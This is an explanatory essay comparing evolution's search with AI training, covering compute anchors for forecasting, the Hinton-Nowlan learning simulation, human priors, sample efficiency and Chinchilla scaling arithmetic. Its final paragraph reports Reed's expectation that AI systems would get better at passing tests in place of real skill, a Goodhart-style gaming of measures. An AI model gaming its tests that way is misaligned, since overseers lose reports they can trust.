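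Deadly environments further slow the evolution of intelligence. An animal that will probably be eaten within weeks has little time to benefit from being a good learner. Selection for learning ability is therefore weak, so each improvement spreads slowly and delays later improvements that depend on it. Much selection also goes into races between immune systems and parasites, in which each side has to keep changing just to keep up with the other. Designers can select software for intelligence without also selecting it for resistance to disease.

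Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though some large change would make it better. Designers who notice this can search more widely for a while, or set a series of gradually harder tests so that small changes keep bringing improvement.

Finally, evolution has no record of failed mutations. A mutation that kills every embryo carrying it will still appear again, whereas a program can store a list of failed changes. Natural selection also doesn't use similarities between mutations. An engineer who had seen a hundred changes to one component fail would try a different component, but a hundred failed mutations in one gene don't make further mutations there less likely.

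Evolution may be somewhat less blind than this suggests. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* points out that some bacteria can take in DNA from other bacteria, in effect reusing code that already worked elsewhere, and that larger organisms have barriers against chaotic mutations. These mechanisms make some useless trials rarer, but they do not record what failed.

Shulman and Bostrom expect further savings from tests that use less computation. Judging a candidate's competence might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime, and an artificial world built to reward abstract reasoning could work better than a copy of nature. They could not estimate the total saving, so the table shows how much of Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP would remain under each of the three totals they mention as possible. The last column shows how much each of the six sources of waste would have to contribute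 if they were independent and equally large.

| Saving, in orders of magnitude | FLOP remaining | Equivalent to | Saving needed from each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10³⁶ | Ten trillion GPT-3 training runs | 7-fold |
| 10 | 10³¹ | A hundred million GPT-3 training runs | 46-fold |
| 25 | 10¹⁶ | One second on the K computer | 15,000-fold |

The search could be anywhere from hopeless to trivial. The sources of savings overlap, since a race against parasites is one example of selection for something other than intelligence, so multiplying separate estimates would overstate the total. The list makes a large saving plausible but doesn't show that it would be large enough to make the search feasible.

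### How learning can shorten an evolutionary search

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, used a simple simulation to show how one kind of shortcut works. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene of type 1 creates the connection, type 0 leaves it out, and type ? installs a switch that the organism can set during its life. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible arrangements is useful. An organism with 19 correct connections gets no more benefit than one with none correct, so an ordinary evolutionary search can't favor organisms that are closer to the useful arrangement.

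Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, give the settings. The population has 1,000 organisms, and their genes start as 25% type 1, 25% type 0 and 50% switches. Each organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its switches. If it finds the useful arrangement on trial *g*, it stops, and its fitness is

w = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g) / 1,000

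An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with the right arrangement has a fitness of 20. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit the original genes, including the switches, but not the settings the parents discovered.

A single guess is no better than before. For each gene, the chance of a correct connection is 1/4 (born correct) plus 1/2 × 1/2 (a switch that happens to be set correctly), so the chance for all 20 is

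(1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2)²⁰ = 1/2²⁰

But if 1,000 organisms make 1,000 guesses each, the population makes a million guesses per generation, almost as many as there are arrangements. Most of these guesses cannot succeed in the first generation, because only about three organisms have no type 0 gene. Even so, the chance that at least one organism succeeds is about 43%, compared with 0.1% for a population of the same size that cannot learn.

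Learning then lets evolution improve the design gradually, because organisms closer to the right design succeed earlier and have more offspring. Each correct gene that replaces a switch halves the average number of guesses needed. An organism with no wrong genes needs about 1,024 guesses if it has ten switches, 512 if it has nine, and 32 if it has five. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the type 0 genes are gone by about the twentieth generation, leaving 55% type 1 and 45% switches.

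That is about 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so that random search would be expected to need. But learning doesn't reduce the number of guesses, since twenty generations allow up to 20 million, about 20 times the number of possible arrangements. It still saves time and energy, because a guess during life takes much less of both than producing a new organism.

Hinton and Nowlan attribute the remaining switches to weak selection, since organisms can learn the last few settings almost immediately. Five switches indeed reduce fitness by only about 3%. But nine of the 20 genes (45%) remain switches, and setting nine still takes hundreds of guesses, so chance probably plays a part too. The model has no mutation, so if a type 1 gene disappears from one position in every organism, it can never return there.

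#### Whether the search was hopeless without learning

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that mating would break up the right combination faster than selection could spread it. Santos and colleagues found that this was wrong. An organism with the right combination has a fitness of 20, and about one in 19 of its offspring keeps the combination intact, so it leaves about 20/19, or just over one, offspring that also have it. In their simulations with 1,000 organisms that could not learn, the right combination took over within 150 generations in 14 runs out of 100. With about 10,000 organisms, it almost always took over eventually.

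Learning still helped, but by less than the original paper implied. Hinton and Nowlan had written that a learning trial could be almost as useful to the search as a whole new organism, but Santos and colleagues estimated that it was about a tenth as useful. The benefit also depends on carefully chosen parameters. With 20 genes, half of them switches, each organism has 1,000 trials to search about 1,000 settings. With 30 genes and the same number of trials, the search would take more than 1,000 generations, however large the population.

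The model also assumes that organisms can recognise the right arrangement when they find it, and that the arrangement stays the same for generations. Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and conceded that the effect is of little interest if real evolutionary problems already have smooth slopes.

AI developers can use an inner loop of learning to reward an incomplete design for being close to a working one. Random guessing is about the worst possible inner loop, and Hinton and Nowlan expected better learning procedures to strengthen the effect. But evolution had this advantage too. Animals were learning for most of the period that the evolution anchor covers, and the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP include the computation their brains used to learn. An inner loop therefore saves developers computation relative to the anchor only to the extent that their learning methods are better than an animal's.

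Houghton shows that cooperation can have a similar effect. In his version, organisms cannot learn but form groups of four, and a group succeeds if its members have all 20 correct genes between them. The average organism quickly goes from six correct genes to 16. After that, progress slows because 97% of groups at that level already succeed.

### What evolution threw away

Organisms cannot write what they learn into their genes. Hinton and Nowlan point out that doing so would require working backwards from an adult brain, through all its learning and development, to the genes that would have produced it. AI developers can pass on what a network has learned much more easily, because its abilities are in its parameters, which they can copy exactly.

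Pope's argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* centres on this difference. In most species, a generation performs many billions of steps of learning and then dies, and selection changes the mix of genes only slightly before the next generation starts again. Humans escaped this cycle when culture began to preserve some of what each generation learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years. He calculates that if one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

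That figure treats one update in one brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope suspects the brain's update is worth more, but nobody has measured the value of either. The share that enters culture is also an illustrative guess. The broader point does not depend on the exact numbers, because human abilities grew enormously while the brain's basic design changed very little.

Pope does not expect a new method to produce a sudden leap in AI, because he thinks AI development wastes nothing comparable to the billions of learning steps that evolution discarded. Developers use small models to choose the training method and then put most of the computation into one large run, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them and keeping only a slightly better design.

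New models usually start from scratch, so developers also discard some learning, but the amount is modest. If each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest. Pope also doubts that OpenAI used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. Even if he is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the potential gain is tiny compared with a factor of a billion.

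Experiments with two-level training give Pope some further support. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning originally used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, but later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of that computation. Pope thinks AI progress could still become very fast in other ways, if AI systems contribute to AI research or collect new data to teach themselves useful skills. He expects either to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

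### How many full training runs designers might need

Designers who supply the learning algorithm still have to get its settings right, which may take several attempts. Byrnes guesses that it would take 10 to 100 full training runs. In Cotra's framework, a human childhood takes about 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ per second for 10⁹ seconds), so those runs would take 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Even the higher figure is fifteen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Cotra gave the childhood figure only 5% weight. One reader of the forecast estimated by eye that adopting Byrnes's guess and changing nothing else would give roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2035.

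Byrnes expects so few runs partly because, he argues, automated search works best for programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs, for example, runs in a fraction of a second but has to capture countless details of shape and colour. By contrast, one training run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the algorithm may rest on a few general principles that people can work out. Byrnes also wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, though that was in 2021, before the latest work on automated discovery of learning rules.

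Slow runs also limit how much an automated outer loop could learn. Byrnes thinks an early system would need at least weeks or months to build a common-sense understanding of the world from scratch. A search that waited for each run to finish would yield only dozens of bits of information on a human timescale. Twenty bits are enough to choose one design from about a million, but even a one-kilobyte program contains about 8,000 bits. Such a search could tune a human design but could hardly invent one. Engineers learn much more from each run because they can inspect what went wrong, form hypotheses and test them on a smaller scale.

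The last reason is speed. If the best learning algorithm has to sort a list or look something up in memory, a programmer can use a computer's ordinary functions. An algorithm that a search builds entirely inside a neural network would have to imitate those functions with matrix multiplications, which Byrnes expects to be slower, possibly by orders of magnitude.

These are good reasons to doubt that developers will repeat evolution's search, but they give less support to the guess of 10 to 100. That guess covers tuning an algorithm whose main principles are already known. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes a proposal by the economist David Roodman to model two levels of training together, with researchers' exploration of possible designs as the outer loop, the counterpart of evolution. In that model, the outer loop also includes decades of failed ideas and small experiments.

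AI developers may already have enough computation for Byrnes's scenario. If the largest training run grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it would use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, more than his entire budget. If he is right, the main obstacle is now the missing algorithm, and we cannot predict from FLOP counts when someone will find it.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

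Yudkowsky made this kind of objection to Cotra's forecast in a December 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, explains his argument. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky thinks brains and chips use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts of computation is equally uninformative.

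He also rejected Cotra's assumption that better methods would halve the computation needed every two or three years. He estimated that this implied a roughly 50-fold gain between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers could have matched any 2021 result using 2006 methods and 50 times as much computation, which he considered absurd. He expected progress to come from new kinds of algorithm instead. He thought these would probably reduce the computation needed, because they would make training less like blind search and more like the way a child learns from experience.

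Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had commissioned Cotra's report, replied later that month. He said Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption the report did not make, that developers would use the expensive method in the model. Cotra had claimed only that by the time developers could afford that method, they would probably have used either it or a cheaper one. On this reading, the estimate was a soft upper limit, and clever shortcuts would only make the date earlier.

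Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer in his essay. He argued that a method requiring a lot of computation sets an upper limit only if it works, and he suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would stop helping at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky did not expect that exact design to be enough either, but he thought something fairly close to it, with far more computation and decades of refinement, would be a strong contender. Deep learning had led the field for nearly ten years, and he saw little reason to be confident that something else would replace it by 2040.

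Cotra's median forecast now looks much too late, as Yudkowsky predicted. But AI has since advanced well beyond GPT-3 with neural networks and gradient descent, much as Karnofsky expected, and most of the forecast's error came from underestimating how fast people would improve those methods. Yudkowsky had allowed that if AI arrived as early as 2025, it might come by a route some researchers already knew.

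He returned to the dispute in late 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, which asks whether Cotra's long timelines had controlled the foundation's funding. One commenter defended biological anchors as a flawed way to forecast AI, but better than any other. The defence relies on a pattern that human inventions differ from their natural counterparts by roughly similar amounts in many fields. The commenter admitted that the evidence for this pattern was slight, mainly an eight-page document. Even if the pattern holds, it compares finished products, such as an eye and a camera, and does not show how much search each took to develop.

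### Evidence from outside evolution

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the optimistic argument needs a further premise, that engineers will find a quicker method than evolution did. Evolution's success may show that intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce, but that premise needs separate support. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument at all, since good enough engineers could solve problems that evolution never could.

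Moravec met a version of this objection as early as 1976. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, warned that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. It also suggested that the computers of 1976 might be powerful enough if people knew how to program them. If so, better ideas could save an enormous amount of computation, but nobody could be sure of finding them.

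The history of software gives some idea of how fast designers find such savings. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, compared chess programs about twenty years apart. With the newer software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. At that pace, a saving of five orders of magnitude would take about 60 years. However, the saving is far larger when measured at the level of play reached in 2015, which the old programs could hardly approach on any amount of hardware.

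Language models have improved much faster. If it continued, the threefold annual gain in Crox's review would produce five orders of magnitude of improvement in about ten years, ten orders in 21 years and 25 orders in 52 years. These rates measure improvements to programs that people had already designed, so they exclude whatever designers saved by not simulating evolution, which no one has measured.

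## The view that fast learners rely on what evolution and culture already learned

The third view holds that fast learners, whether people or machines, get much of what they need from evolution and culture. A child can learn the word "hedgehog" from one picture because they can already tell an animal from its surroundings and know that things have names. Developers didn't have to simulate evolution to build today's language models, because the models could learn from what people had written. A language model can follow an invented notation after one example because it has already read many others. These examples don't show that a learner without such prior knowledge would be fast.

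Some of the inheritance is cultural. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, gives an example from the anthropologist Joe Henrich and others. A certain bean is poisonous unless the cook correctly completes all ten steps of a complicated process. People could discover this process only by trying things over many generations, but a child can learn it from a parent. Counting only the child's attempts would miss nearly all the trial and error behind the skill.

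Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, applies the same reasoning to language models. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so evolution must have built in most of the skill. AI developers do not know how to repeat that process, so they train networks to imitate documents from the internet instead, which gives the networks enough built-in knowledge for RL to work. Karpathy worked on an early OpenAI project that tried, without this step, to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model.

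Karpathy separates the facts a network picks up in pretraining from the internal procedures it develops for solving problems. These procedures include in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from the text in the prompt without any change to the network's parameters. Patel compares pretraining with in-context learning using a version of Llama 3 that has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its parameters can hold only about 0.07 bits per token of training text. When the model processes a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than learning, but they help explain why a model can use a chapter in its prompt far more precisely than one in its training data.

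### What people bring to a new game

In the best-known experiment on human priors, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature (*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, 2018). They told players to finish quickly but did not explain the goal. They redrew the game to hide one kind of clue at a time, without changing the layout or the shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version.

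| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unfamiliar sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace all objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hide where a player can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (coins for enemies, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
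| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Hiding which parts of the screen were objects hurt performance more than any other single change. People evidently explore by heading for whatever stands out, and this helps them more than knowing what a key or a spike means. When all the visual clues were removed, they moved almost at random. Many gave up, and many of those who finished said they had done it only by memorising the level.

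Dubey and colleagues trained an RL agent on a smaller game of the same kind to check that the altered games were not simply harder to see. They gave the agent a built-in curiosity reward because standard methods failed when the only reward came at the end. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the climbable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network had its own prior that the same pattern means the same thing anywhere on the screen.

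The experiment shows that priors matter a great deal, but they may not account for the whole gap. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the original version of the smaller game, and the agent needed about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. After Dubey and colleagues removed the meaningful pictures, people needed 6,500 and the agent's total hardly changed, so people were still about 600 times more efficient. Even with an elevenfold slowdown, like the one in the last row of the table, people would have been more than a hundred times as efficient as that 2018 agent. Players with no visual clues still knew that games have goals and that things fall. Their remaining advantage could have come from this knowledge, from a better learning algorithm, or from both.

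The experiment also cannot separate what evolution supplied from what the players had learned since birth, because the players were adults. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants seem to acquire these priors in roughly the order of their importance in the game. Babies have some notion of an object by two months, group similar things at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at around 18 months or later. That pattern fits an inherited starting point followed by a lot of learning.

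Good priors can also mislead. In another test, players saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found bonuses hidden in the empty space by chance.

In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues gave a program general assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do. The program did not use deep learning, so the result shows how much such assumptions help, but not how a neural network could acquire them.

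### The gap that priors may not explain

Patel thinks inheritance explains too little of why people learn from so much less data than language models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million words by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the ratio is 50,000 for one trained on 10 trillion.

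Patel's other examples come from the physical world. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the preceding 16 years as training, Patel puts the total at a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of what Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars. People can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work with one after millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

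One reply is that evolution was humanity's pretraining, so a fair count of human training would include it. The first of Patel's two answers is that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network.

#### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had worked out the numbers some years earlier. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from the roughly 3 × 10⁹ letters of the human genome. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds less than 1 gigabyte. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a full byte per letter.) A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a complete wiring diagram would need

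10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter described the brain. A very simple animal's wiring diagram can fit in its genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and by the same method its wiring diagram takes only about 7 kilobytes. In larger animals, the genome has to contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of connections.

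Zador nevertheless concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt walks within hours of birth. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by another species still dig their own species' burrows. Often evolution supplies a framework that experience fills in. For example, young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on the place. Like Griffiths, Zador thinks that a network trained from scratch also has to do evolution's work, so he suggests that supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, could just as well be called "supervised evolution".

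Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who formerly worked at DeepMind, thinks the most valuable part of the inheritance is a set of loss functions and reward functions, the measures of error and success that determine what a brain learns. Language models mostly train on one simple loss, which measures how well they predict the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many, for different brain areas and stages of development. A reward function may take one line of code, as Patel remarks in the interview, so even a thousand would need little space.

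Such functions can cover things that evolution never encountered. Marblestone explains how using a theory of Byrnes's, with fear of spiders as an example. An old, hard-wired part of the brain makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Another part learns to predict the flinch, and its inputs include everything the person has learned about the world, such as the word "spider". Soon the word alone can trigger the reaction. Evolution had to specify only the flinch and the predictor, and the person learned the link to the word. Marblestone finds some support in surveys of mouse brain cells, which have found many more specialised cell types in these older regions than in the cortex, where most flexible learning happens. He describes this as a direction for research rather than an established result.

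Karpathy largely accepted the point about size when Patel raised it. He agreed that evolution must have compressed its results drastically and that a genome contains learning algorithms rather than a finished network. He also thinks language models may now rely too much on remembered facts, and he would like to remove some of those facts and keep only the problem-solving ability. Pretraining differs from evolution in this respect, because evolution passed on very little specific knowledge of the human world.

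The argument from genome size rules out an inherited copy of a trained brain, but it doesn't settle how much learning evolution saves each person, because a small prior can replace a lot of data. For example, the assumption built into a convolutional network takes only a few lines of code, and it spares the network from learning every object separately in every position. A small genome may even help. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) reports that compressing a network's wiring into a much smaller description pushed the network towards simple, reusable circuits. Zador notes that a lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of a human's, so biology does not impose a firm limit at 1 gigabyte.

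#### Learning one more skill

Patel's second answer is that people learn more efficiently than models even when both already have an education. A programmer does not need a hundred professors to learn another language, but AI companies still pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for tasks like polishing a Word document. The model then attempts each exercise hundreds or thousands of times. If pretraining had caught up with evolution, he argues, the next skill should take little expert help or practice.

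Current models can learn some skills from very little data. A model can read the documentation for unfamiliar software once and use it correctly, and it can adopt a codebase's conventions within a session. One of Patel's readers suggested that models may learn a new language from a prompt with less data than a person would need. Companies use expensive training for skills that a model must perform reliably for millions of users without instructions in the prompt, and they can spread the cost over all those users. Patel accepts that this makes very inefficient training profitable. But the expense suggests that current methods are poor at turning a little experience into lasting skills, which people do all the time.

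### Sensory data, brain size and fair comparisons

Several people have replied that the figure of 200 million words leaves out most of what a person learns from. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. A 12-year-old has been awake for roughly 2 × 10⁸ seconds, so one eye has sent about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. A language model trained on 40 trillion tokens of text, at four bits per token, has received about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received around twelve times as much data as the model.

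Patel's own estimate of the sensory total is thousands of times lower, equivalent to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The two figures differ so much because most of what an eye sees each second repeats the second before, and nobody knows how much counts as new.

Evidence from blind people avoids this uncertainty. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people blind from birth, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else, except in tasks that directly depend on a missing sense. If the quantity of data mattered much, the first group should be far behind in general intelligence and the second further still. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts a child's visual data should also count the images that current models train on.

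This seems to be the strongest evidence against the sensory explanation, because it doesn't depend on how anyone converts eyesight into tokens. It doesn't show that people learn from words alone, since a person who is deaf and blind still has touch, movement and years of contact with other people. Patel also argues that deaf people who use signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This argument is less convincing, because sign languages are full languages and a child of signing parents sees a great deal of one.

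There is a similar dispute about whether it is fair to compare how long people and machines take to learn to drive. A teenager's 20 or 30 hours behind the wheel follow a childhood of seeing, moving and watching other people drive, which a randomly initialised network has not had. Byrnes agrees that comparing only the hours of driving is unfair, and he proposes a fairer test in which a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours in real cars with little instruction. He argues that no existing algorithm would then drive like a person, because if one could, someone would have used this method instead of doing the far harder work that Waymo and Tesla undertook.

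One possible answer is that the resulting network would be too large to run on a car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while a large language model typically runs on machines with more than 1,000. Byrnes rejects this explanation, and it could not explain why nobody has demonstrated such a driver in a simulator, where size matters less. The lack of a demonstration is reasonable evidence that current algorithms are missing something, but it doesn't show how much.

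Size may also matter for learning language. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, and Patel estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the leading models roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a connection is worth about one parameter, the brain might need less data simply because it is bigger. Byrnes concedes that this explanation is coherent but thinks it is wrong, because brains differ from enormous language models in many other ways. For example, brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex do not look like the layers of a language model. A published formula can be used to estimate how much size alone could contribute.

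### What unlimited parameters would save

In 2022, DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla to test how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

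L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the added loss from having too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

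Training takes about 6ND operations, so for a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when a small shift from one to the other makes no difference, which happens when

α × A / Nᵅ = β × B / Dᵝ

At that point the parameter penalty is β/α = 0.28/0.34, or 0.82 times the data penalty. Now suppose that parameters are free and unlimited. The parameter penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss returns to where it was. Because the data penalty falls only as D to the power 0.28, the amount of data needed shrinks by a factor of

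1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The result doesn't depend on the budget, A, B or E. Patel rounds it to ten. Both figures are tiny compared with a gap of 50,000 or more.

The exact saving depends on the formula's constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the originally published constants fit poorly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a saving of 7.1 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text, with both exponents equal to 0.353, which also gives 7.1.

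The starting point matters more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train many models on far more text than this balance recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 214 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A model like this has too few parameters for the amount of text it is trained on, so adding parameters saves more data.

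| Starting point | Saving with published constants | Saving with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Best balance for a fixed budget | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 12 times | 33 times |

Most of this reduction in data does not require an infinite network. With the corrected constants, a Llama 3 enlarged to 100 trillion parameters, Patel's figure for the number of connections in the brain, would need 28 times less data. Even the full 33-fold reduction would leave it needing about 460 billion tokens, some 2,300 times the number of words a person encounters by adulthood.

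The formula may be unreliable this far from the models it describes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as models grew beyond the sizes used to fit it. The formula also assumes that a model reads each text once, and developers with spare computation can do better. In *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim and colleagues (2026) used only 200 million tokens, about as many as a person hears. They trained on the data repeatedly, used stronger safeguards against memorising it, made the models larger and combined the predictions of several. This let them match their baseline with 5.17 times less data. The gain overlaps with the savings in the table, because both include larger models, but even if the two multiplied in full, a gap of more than 400 times would remain.

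Two of Patel's readers objected to using loss as the measure. People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so a person with 200 million words of experience has not matched the model's loss and was not trying to. A small fall in loss might also bring a large jump in ability, for instance by making a model much better at learning from its prompt. Both objections are sound, and they mean that no single ratio describes the gap between people and models. They do not support the claim that brain size explains the gap, because that claim also relies on a formula for loss.

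Patel infers that people are on a different scaling curve. That seems likely, but we couldn't tell from performance alone whether people have a better learning algorithm or a better inherited prior, since either could change the constants that describe how quickly data reduces error. If the difference is a prior, copying it might require repeating much of evolution's search or writing only a few thousand well-chosen lines of code, and we can't tell which from the amount of text a child hears.

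### A protein 500 million years away

In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (*Science*, 2025), Hayes and colleagues described ESM3, a network that learned directly from evolution's results. They trained it on billions of natural proteins, and it fills in missing parts of a protein's sequence, shape and function, much as a language model fills in words.

The researchers used the model to design a new fluorescent protein, like those that glow in some jellyfish and corals. They first made fewer than a hundred of its designs in the laboratory. One glowed faintly and was unlike any known fluorescent protein. Starting from that one, the model generated a second set of designs, including a protein about as bright as natural ones. This brighter protein shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. Natural fluorescent proteins that differ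 this much have typically been evolving separately for more than 500 million years, the figure that gave the paper its title.

The search needed only two rounds of laboratory tests to reach a working design that chance mutation would be very unlikely to find in a comparable time. Changing 42% of a protein at random would almost always stop it from working, so the network must have learned a good deal about which combinations work.

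But the model learned this from proteins that remained after more than three billion years of natural selection. Hayes and colleagues also gave it the few parts of a known protein that produce the glow as a starting point. The 500 million years measure evolutionary distance rather than effort, since corals were not evolving toward a new way to glow during that time, and many of the differences between their proteins probably built up by chance while the function stayed the same. Nobody knows how many trials the model saved, because nobody knows how many a designer without evolution's examples would have needed. Even with those examples, Hayes and colleagues had to make the proteins and measure their light to find out which ones worked.

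## The view that real-world feedback sets the pace

Hayes and colleagues could generate new protein designs much faster than they could make and measure them. Some people expect the same problem to limit AI in general, because a system cannot improve at a task faster than it gets feedback on whether its attempts worked. A chess program gets the result of a practice game within seconds, but a company's founder may wait years to find out whether the plan was any good, and a faster computer doesn't shorten that wait.

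In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel asks why AI agents have improved at using websites much more slowly than at coding and mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an agent bought the right item online or filed a tax return. He gives several reasons but thinks people underrate the difficulty of practice. A developer can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of an unfinished program to complete, but can't have them all practise the checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel concludes that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning developers can run many attempts side by side from the same starting point. Karpathy had listed similar conditions in a post quoted by the software developer Willison (2025): the learner must be able to start again, make many attempts and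 receive a reward.

Developers can build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI systems can write those copies themselves. He sees no similar solution for winning a court case, running an election campaign or building a business. Each happens once, over months or years, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times, changing one decision at a time, to see which ones mattered.

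### Whether better sample efficiency can replace practice

Patel argues that AI systems must learn far more from each real-world attempt, since they will get so few. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks that would not be enough. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks the relevant data do not exist, so even a learner that needed a thousand times less data would have nothing to learn from. He rejects the idea that AI systems could automate AI research and then become superhuman at everything without learning from the world outside the data centre. He expects such systems to get better at passing tests instead. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

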